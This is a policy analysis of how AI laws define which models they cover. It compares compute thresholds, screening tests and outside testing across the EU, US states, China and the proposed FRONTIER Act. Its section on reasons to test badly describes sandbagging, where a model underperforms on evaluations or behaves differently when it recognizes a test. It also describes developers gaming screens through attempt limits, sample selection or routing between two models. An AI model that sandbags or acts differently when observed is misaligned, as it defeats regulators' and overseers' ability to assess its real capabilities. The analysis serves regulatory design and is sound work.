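In practice, a capability trigger needs some evidence that takes less work to collect than a full evaluation, and a rule for developers who don't collect it.

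### A compute line with a right to rebut

The EU addresses this problem by presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and letting the provider argue otherwise. The provider can estimate its compute before training, so it can tell whether the presumption applies without testing the model. If it declines to test the model's capabilities, the model stays in the upper tier. A provider above the threshold therefore has a reason to test, which a trigger based only on capabilities does not give it.

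A provider that wants to be exempted from the rules faces the same circularity. The Commission accepts only arguments about the model itself, mainly its capabilities, so the provider must measure or forecast those capabilities to show that it doesn't have to evaluate them. For example, the company with $40 million in revenue that plans a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP might train several smaller versions and benchmark them to forecast the full model's scores. Even if the Commission agreed, the company would be wise to test the finished model in case it turned out stronger than forecast, so it would still do a fair part of a model evaluation.

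The company would still save a good deal of effort, because automated benchmarks take far less work than adversarial testing, in which specialists may spend weeks trying to make a model do harm. It would also be free of the other systemic-risk duties. But general benchmarks only show how a model ranks against others, so the company could leave the upper tier without anyone having checked whether its model helps with weapons.

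If the Commission asked for more than a model's rank, few providers could satisfy it. Technology's Legal Edge points out that it can be difficult to show that a model has not developed emergent properties (abilities that appear unexpectedly) and will not develop them later. Failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because someone else might find a better prompt or connect the model to better tools.

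Below 10^25 FLOP, no presumption applies, so a provider may still have to test a model to find out whether testing is required. A provider that runs no benchmarks faces little regulatory risk until the Commission or its scientific panel notices the model.

### Two-stage screening

Another option is to give every model a cheap screening test and fully evaluate only those whose scores raise concern. Whether this works better than a compute threshold depends on how often the screening test is wrong.

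Suppose developers train 100 new models a year, and five are dangerous. A compute threshold that covers 20 models, four of them dangerous, requires 16 unnecessary evaluations and misses one dangerous model. Suppose instead that every developer had to run a cheap screen that flags 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. On average, it would flag 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones a year. Developers would then run 14 full evaluations, and the screen would miss one dangerous model every two years.

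The table adds two mixed policies. The calculations assume that a full evaluation costs $1 million and is always correct, that a screen costs $20,000, and that the screen's errors don't depend on a model's compute. All of these figures are invented.

| Policy | Cheap screens | Full evaluations | Dangerous models missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate all 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | $100 million |
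| Evaluate the 20 above the compute line | 0 | 20 | 1 | $20 million |
| Screen all 100 and evaluate those flagged | 100 | 14 | 0.5 | $16 million |
| Screen only the 20 above the line and evaluate those flagged | 20 | 5.2 | 1.4 | $5.6 million |
| Evaluate the 20 above the line, screen the other 80 and evaluate those flagged | 80 | 28.8 | 0.1 | $30.4 million |

On these figures, screening every model costs less than using the compute line and misses half as many dangerous models. But the screen would miss more than the compute line if it caught fewer than 80% of dangerous models, and it would cost more if it wrongly flagged more than about 14% of harmless ones.

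The last policy, which uses both the compute line and the screen, misses very few dangerous models. Evaluating all 100 models would cost another $70 million and find, on average, one more dangerous model every ten years. A legislature worried about a catastrophe might still think that worth paying, but more reliable evaluations would probably be a better use of the money. If a full evaluation overlooks one dangerous model in ten, evaluating all 100 would still miss one every two years on average.

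A screen's real error rates would be hard to establish, because evaluators would have to test some of the cleared models in full to learn how many are dangerous. In the example, the screen clears 86 models, of which an average of 0.5 are dangerous. Fully testing ten of the 86 at random would have about a 6% chance of finding a dangerous one, so it could take many years to tell a screen that catches 90% of dangerous models from one that catches 70%.

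In law, this policy would require a little testing from many developers and much more from a few. A law might require anyone who trains a general-purpose model above, say, 10^24 FLOP to run a standard screen and send the result to the regulator, and require a full evaluation only if the result was bad or the model exceeded a higher compute threshold. A developer that didn't send a result would be breaking the law, whether or not its model was dangerous. Developers couldn't avoid the duty to screen by choosing not to test, because it would depend on training compute, which they already know.

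The objection to the screen is its cost to small developers. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested a blanket exemption for models below about 10^26 FLOP, to avoid burdening academic and small developers whose models would contribute little to the overall risk. That was reasonable in 2023, when the paper found no sign that any broadly capable model had sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It is harder to defend now that open models with about a tenth of that compute are only months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. A regulator could also run the screen at public expense, which would cost $2 million a year in the example.

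### Judging a model by similar ones

A regulator could avoid some tests by relying on the results for other models. *Frontier AI Regulation* describes a rule that exempts any model expected to perform worse than one that tests have shown to lack dangerous capabilities. Only models likely to be stronger than the best known-safe model would need testing, and the exempt group would grow as evaluators cleared stronger models.

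*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses a related "epistemic" definition, which separates models that regulators understand from those they don't. The precedent is the US Toxic Substances Control Act, under which the Environmental Protection Agency lists chemicals that companies make or have made in the country. Any substance not on the list counts as new, and a company needs a licence to manufacture it.

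The comparison with chemicals is limited because a chemical is the same substance whoever makes it, while two models of similar size can have very different abilities. If evaluators had cleared Mistral Large 4, a rule based on compute would also have exempted GLM-5.3-Flash, which scored higher but probably used less compute. *Frontier AI Regulation* notes that a model with less compute and data than another can still be stronger because of a better algorithm, and that the information a regulator would need to notice this is often secret.

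The inference is safer within one family of models. If a developer evaluates a model in March and then trains it for another month on customer service, most of the March results probably still hold. But many small changes can add up to a much stronger model.

### Outside tests

If a regulator tests models itself, the developer doesn't have to decide whether the rules apply. The EU has part of such a system, since its scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model and the Commission can designate it. The Great American AI Act, a draft US federal bill, would create a voluntary federal programme for testing models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

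A developer learns its model's capabilities later than its training compute, but outsiders can check capabilities more easily, because anyone with access to a released model can run the tests again. Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders may be able to reproduce the results of a risk evaluation, but may need to monitor a developer's computers to check its training compute.

But the check comes late. If the regulator finds a dangerous ability after a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. To test a model before release, the regulator has to know that it exists, and it needs enough skilled staff and either the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access. An office with about 40 safety specialists couldn't fully evaluate 100 models a year, though it could perhaps manage the 14 that a good screen would flag.

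Outside testing also leaves the burden of proof with the regulator. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that providers know far more about their models than regulators do, which gives them room to evade a rule when the regulator has to show non-compliance. They cite this as a reason policymakers have proposed shifting the burden to providers. The EU's presumption shifts it for models above the compute threshold.

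### Reasons to test badly

The figures in the table are based on the assumption that everyone tests honestly. A capability trigger gives developers a reason not to, because a high score brings more duties.

The simplest response is not to test. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide whether it covered them. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which companies published nothing and outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies were breaking the law or had concluded that they were exempt.

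Weak testing is harder to detect. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers design their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch, when they should try to find as many failures as possible. It also calls self-evaluation structurally incapable of ensuring safety. That seems too strong, since OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. But OpenAI wrote that framework itself, and the laws that covered the models based their duties on facts other than this rating. A company might be less candid if the same finding triggered new legal duties.

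A developer can weaken a test without faking the results. If a model solves a hacking task in 5% of attempts, it will usually fail a test that allows one attempt, but an attacker who can make 64 independent attempts has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. A screening test therefore has to specify how many attempts the model gets, how long it may reason and which tools it can use. Otherwise, developers can choose settings that produce low scores.

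A model can also fall below a capability threshold by chance. Suppose a law covers any model that solves at least half of a set of tasks, and a model can solve 55% of all such tasks. On a random sample of 100 tasks, it would score below half about 13% of the time. If the developer could draw five separate samples and report only the lowest score, the chance of reporting a score below half would be about 50%. With a single sample of 1,000 tasks, the chance would be less than one in a thousand. A regulator can reduce this risk by choosing the tasks itself and using a large sample, though this makes the screen more expensive.

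Singh and colleagues identify another weakness in laws with several criteria. They prove that a regulator who sees only a service's outputs can exclude every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one only if any random mixture of two non-compliant services is also non-compliant. A rule that requires providers to meet all of several criteria usually doesn't satisfy this condition, even if each criterion works well alone.

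This result means that a scope trigger with two capability tests can be easy to avoid. Suppose a law covers any service that scores above 50% on either a cyberattack test or a biology test. A developer has one model that scores 80% on cyberattacks and 10% on biology, and another with the opposite scores. If its service sends each question to one of the two at random, it averages 45% on both tests and stays out of scope. A user who asks the same question several times will soon reach the model that can answer it. A regulator could prevent this by testing each model separately, if it knew there were two. The paper's experiments concern fairness and models that rely on misleading patterns in data, so the effect on tests of dangerous capability is still untested.

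A model can also perform below its real ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train it to fail certain questions, or the model might have learned to recognize tests and behave differently in them without the developer intending it. Ordinary safety training can also lower scores. Some models scored near zero on the CyberGym-E2E-AA test because they refused the task, and a screen that recorded only the score would have cleared them. Evaluators can try training the model to attempt the tasks first, but that requires access and time, so the screen is no longer quick and easy.

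If these tactics cut the share of dangerous models that the screen flags from 90% to 50%, the screen would miss 2.5 of the five in the example, while the compute line would still miss one. Developers can also avoid a compute line by training more efficiently or misreporting their compute figures. But cutting compute normally makes a model weaker, as Heim and Koessler point out, whereas weak testing doesn't.

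Benchmarks also stop separating models once most new ones score 95% or more. In the example, a screen on which every model scores high would flag all 100 models and save nothing. Saturation would be just as much of a problem for the EU's test, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. If the leaders score 97% on a benchmark and a much weaker model scores 95%, the weaker model's provider can't use that benchmark to show that the model is behind.

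*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for a capability-based alternative to the compute threshold. It proposed making this optional because benchmarks saturate and change quickly and nobody has standardized how to use them, and it preferred compute as the more practical measure for now. But providers would presumably choose an optional capability test only when it took them out of scope.

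A regulator can replace an outdated benchmark, and the Commission may add benchmarks under Article 51(3). But each replacement needs a new threshold, and the regulator would have to retest older models to interpret the new scores.

### The proposal for a definition kept by CAISI

In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published the most direct recent proposal for a capability-based definition in US law. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado calls on Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing and standards body, to write a "dynamic" definition of a frontier model. CAISI would consult the private sector, base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks the laws address, and update it regularly.

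She bases her case on the false alarms and misses that a compute threshold produces, and she expects both to increase. She compares the false alarms to a tax because developers of harmless models have to pay for risk frameworks, audits and reports.

The reasoning about missed models is sound. The evidence for false alarms is weaker because it relies on Epoch AI's projection of how many models will pass 10^26 FLOP, and that projection may be too high.

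The most serious objection is that the proposal doesn't explain how a developer would find out whether the definition covers its model. If CAISI defined a frontier model as one that can carry out a particular kind of cyberattack, a developer would have to test for that ability and would have incentives to test badly. It also couldn't know before training whether the model would qualify, so the law could hardly require it to secure the model's weights during training. The article mentions none of the possible remedies, such as a compute filter, a duty to screen or testing by CAISI.

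The proposal also has two aims that can conflict. Maldonado wants a definition based on dangerous capabilities, but she also wants to keep the category to a "relatively small number of models", and she cites the EU's comparison with the most advanced models as an example. If 60 models could help an amateur attack a hospital's network, a definition based on danger would cover all 60, while one based on rank might cover five. Congress would need to tell CAISI which to use, because the choice determines whether a capability still triggers duties once it is common.

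Updating a definition can also be slow. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a US agency that changes a regulation normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them, which can take several months to several years. White House review of significant rules typically adds several more months. Open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, so a definition could be out of date by the time it takes effect. Congress could shorten the procedure by statute.

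Courts could also reject CAISI's definition. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Loper Bright, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so Congress would have to explicitly give CAISI the power to define the term. But a very broad grant might exceed the constitutional limits on how much lawmaking power Congress can delegate to an agency. Congress could reduce that risk by listing the relevant dangers in the statute and leaving CAISI to choose the tests and scores.

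CAISI would depend heavily on the companies its definitions cover, because they have the best models and much of the expertise. *Frontier AI Regulation* warns that rules based on private-sector expertise may tilt towards industry. CAISI's authority might also be short-lived. The Great American AI Act would give it a basis in statute and have it suggest updates to the definitions, but the Cato Institute notes that the draft's provisions on CAISI would expire after three years.

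The Center had asked for something easier to apply two months earlier, in June, when it urged the draft's sponsors to add a "dynamic compute-threshold mechanism", according to ITIF's *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). *Frontier AI Regulation* had suggested a version of this in 2023, with a formula that would lower the compute threshold as new models do better on standard benchmarks, much as some dollar amounts in US law rise with inflation.

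Under such a rule, CAISI would measure capability and developers would only have to count compute. Suppose its tests in January showed that new models trained with 4 × 10^25 operations could match models that had needed 10^26 a year earlier. The threshold for the following year would fall to 4 × 10^25, and a developer planning a run in March would know whether the law covered it. CAISI would test a sample of models at its own expense, so no developer could avoid coverage by declining to test its own.

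This seems more workable than the August proposal, though it would still miss models that are unusually strong for their compute, including most distilled ones. To catch those, the rules would need to let CAISI add individual models, as the Commission can by designation, or require smaller developers to run a screening test.

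## Who can move the thresholds, and what federal bills would do to them

Regulators in the EU and China can change which models their rules cover, but changing the scope in the three US states takes a new statute. A bill now before Congress would create a federal threshold and let an official raise it but not lower it.

| Law | Who can change the trigger | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or the Council can block the change |
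| EU guidelines on counting compute | The Commission alone | The Court of Justice can reject its reading |
| California SB 53 | The Legislature, after yearly recommendations | No duty to act on them |
| New York and Illinois | Presumably only the legislatures | Agencies can fill in details |
| China's Interim Measures | The agencies that issued them | Few outside checks |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Increases only, with 180 days' notice |

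### The Commission's two methods

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. Under Article 97, such an act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months. With drafting and consultation, a change would probably take most of a year. The state of the art could justify either raising or lowering the 10^25 threshold.

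The Commission can change its guidelines faster because it needs nobody's consent. Between the April 2025 draft and the final version that July, it raised the indicative threshold for general-purpose models tenfold and replaced its fixed fine-tuning threshold with the one-third rule. The guidelines can't change the 10^25 threshold, but they affect which models reach it. For example, a new sentence on reinforcement learning could move a reasoning model across the threshold.

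### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to three definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The aim is for "frontier model" to cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to cover developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to cover well-resourced frontier developers. The Department must weigh how predictable, simple and externally verifiable the definitions are, along with the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. It must also consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and align its recommendations with any federal definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

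The main weakness of the current compute test is that outsiders have trouble verifying whether a model meets it. The simplest remedy would be to require developers to publish their training compute, but the Department would exceed its instructions by proposing that, because its task covers only the definitions.

The instruction to keep the definitions at the frontier also favours higher thresholds, at least if the Department measures the frontier by compute. Orrick says the review guards against "scope creep", in which more developers pass 10^26 as computing gets cheaper. The opposite problem, a dangerous model below the threshold, appears in the law's findings but not in the goals for the definitions. The Department could address it by recommending a capability test alongside the compute test, since a model can be at the frontier without using the most compute.

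Until September 2025, the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The California Assembly's committee analysis lists the removal of this power among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, and gives no separate reason. One reasonable objection to the power is that the Attorney General, who also enforces the law, could have widened its scope and then sued the companies it newly covered. But the amendment didn't give the power to a more neutral body, and it left the Department with only an advisory role.

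No report had appeared by August 2026, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, which tracks the filings. Even a report filed on time would not change the law by itself. If legislators acted on it as quickly as an ordinary session allows, they would pass a bill by September 2027, and new definitions would normally apply from January 2028. By then, at the rates of progress that Epoch AI cites, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today might take between 1.9 × 10^25 and 5.6 × 10^25.

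*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 led by Scott Singer, lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the early design choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. It presents the law mainly as a way to generate evidence for later policy. That makes scope more important, because the state will get little evidence about models from developers the law doesn't cover.

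### New York, Illinois and China

New York's thresholds are in the act itself, so DIGIT, the new office in the Department of Financial Services, presumably can't change them. But it can make rules, which could settle questions the definitions leave open, such as when an investor "controls" a developer. Illinois would probably also need a new statute to change its thresholds.

A legislature can act quickly when its leaders agree. New York replaced its whole test about three months after Hochul signed the original act, but legislators did that as part of a bargain with the governor. A technical update to a threshold will rarely get the same attention.

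China's trigger has no numerical threshold, and the agencies that wrote the Interim Measures can amend them without going through the legislature. They often don't need to, because they can interpret "public opinion attributes" broadly or create a new procedure, as they did with large model filing. They can also add a trigger for a new kind of service, as they did with the rules on human-like services, which took effect about three months after they were issued. China's system is probably the most adaptable of these systems, but a company has little protection if officials widen a category without announcing it.

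### Utah copies the state test

The state template has spread beyond Democratic states. Utah's HB 286, by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have used the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations and kept its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. It also had a trigger based on the service, requiring large developers to have a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach.

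On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). A House committee had passed the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports instead that Fiefia withdrew it. Both accounts could be true if he withdrew the bill once it could no longer pass. He has since won a state Senate seat and plans to bring the bill back in the coming session.

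The administration seems to object to state regulation of AI developers in general. The letter can't have been about an unusually low threshold, because Utah used California's numbers. An executive order of December 2025 had already directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The FRONTIER Act

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden some state AI laws for three years. They moved its safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 23 July and lists three sponsors from each party.

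The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would keep the states' threshold of 10^26 operations but change the size test. A large frontier developer would be one whose group had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A third tier, above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would have to hire a federally licensed organization to assess its risk management continuously.

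The table shows how the test applies to the four invented companies from the discussion of revenue, assuming that each has a model above 10^26 and had the same figures in each of three years.

| Company | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Upper tier in the states | Large under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily funded lab | $15 million | $3.6 billion | No | No |
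| Lab with a hedge-fund affiliate | $2.4 billion | $900 million | Yes | No |
| Retailer with one model | $240 billion | $600 million | Yes | No |
| Growing lab | $1.35 billion | $2.7 billion | No | Yes |

The federal test reverses the result for three of the four. It excludes the retailer and covers the growing lab, which seems right, but its revenue condition exempts a lab that has spent $3.6 billion and sold almost nothing. Dropping that condition would cover this lab without covering small companies, since none of them spends $1 billion on AI.

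The bill also recalculates a developer's tier every month. Suppose a lab earns its first revenue, $10 million, in January 2027, and its monthly revenue then grows by $5 million each month. Its total revenue would pass $50 million in April. If it had already spent $1 billion, it would become large on 1 May 2027. Under the state laws, it would stay in the lower tier until January 2029.

The definition of an affiliate looks like a drafting mistake. It covers companies that control each other "through an intermediary", so read literally, it excludes the revenue of a parent that owns its lab directly.

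### A threshold that can only rise

The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. A change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

The criteria for these decisions can require changes that the Under Secretary has no power to make. The Under Secretary must aim for thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could help someone build a weapon, meeting the criteria would require a lower threshold, but only Congress could lower it.

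The bill does reach some smaller models in an emergency. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a frontier model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, an order can suspend its development, deployment or internal use. By default, the order also covers modified and merged versions of the model, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, regardless of how much compute they used. The bill would not reach any other model trained with less than 10^26 operations, even a dangerous one.

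### Which state duties would survive

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois acts as the provision's targets. The states could argue that duties already in force aren't "new", but the word "enforce" and the sponsors' stated aim weaken that argument.

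The main duties attached to the state triggers would therefore no longer apply. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois are outside all three areas and would probably survive, so the 10^26 threshold would still matter for some employees there. The savings clauses also preserve general laws, rules for companies that only use AI, rules protecting minors and rules on the states' own purchasing. Utah's child protection plan would probably survive too, but not the rest of its safety plan.

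It is less clear whether a state could regulate models below the federal threshold. Section 9 covers "an AI model" of any size, which suggests that a state couldn't. But the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so a state could argue that disclosure and audit rules for models between 10^25 and 10^26 fall outside that definition. Incident reporting rules would be harder to defend, because that part of the clause covers safety incidents in general.

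This breadth may explain one objection from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, which warns that drafting problems could extend the clause to state laws protecting patients and consumers. ARI also objects that the clause has no end date and would apply immediately, although the federal system of outside reviewers would take years to build. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal framework, so for some months neither the states nor the federal government might be able to enforce a framework.

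Another safety specialist, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, called the bill the best on AI safety introduced anywhere, though he wanted some flaws fixed, according to a press release that Capitol Releases reproduces.

### The November rewrite

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Then Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. On 19 November Trahan released a new summary that turns Section 9(b) into "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal act would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

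*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him. H.R. 9925 lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The Democrats' 56 seats in the new Senate are short of the 60 votes most bills need, and President Trump could veto a version that leaves stronger state laws in place.

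A federal floor would probably let a state set its own threshold at 10^25, but courts would have to decide what "more protective" means. The size tests could make that awkward, because California's law is stricter for the retailer while the federal bill is stricter for the growing lab. If courts compared whole statutes, one law would have to give way entirely. If they compared them company by company, the retailer would follow California law and the growing lab would follow federal law, which would be workable but complicated.

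Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a December panel that differing state definitions create uncertainty and burden smaller businesses most. That concern is fair for AI laws in general but applies only weakly to these triggers, which are the same in all three states and exclude nearly every small business.

### Fixed or adjustable

A fixed threshold lets a company reserving chips for next year know which rules will apply to its model. It also protects developers from an official who might lower the threshold to reach a company the government dislikes. That risk is real when an administration is willing to intervene against particular bills, as in Utah, and when AI companies are openly at odds with politicians.

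The risk on the other side is capture, where regulated companies persuade the regulator to exempt them. Most people who understand training compute well enough to set a threshold work for AI developers or may soon do so. Three people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports, respectively. This doesn't suggest bad faith, but an office that sets thresholds would hire from the same small group.

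A power only to raise a threshold, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, guards against the first risk but not the second. Companies could lobby for an increase every two years, but nobody could ask the Under Secretary for a reduction. The bill's other safeguards (public comment, published reasons and six months' notice) would work equally well for reductions. Congress could also adopt an objection period like the EU's, or limit each change to a factor of three.

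Six months' notice wouldn't protect every plan, since a developer may reserve chips earlier. But most developers who misjudged the threshold would only have to publish a transparency report and do some incident reporting, a small burden compared with a training run that costs over $100 million. The case for a fixed threshold is stronger where the duties are heavier, as in the EU, but the Commission can already raise or lower the threshold there.
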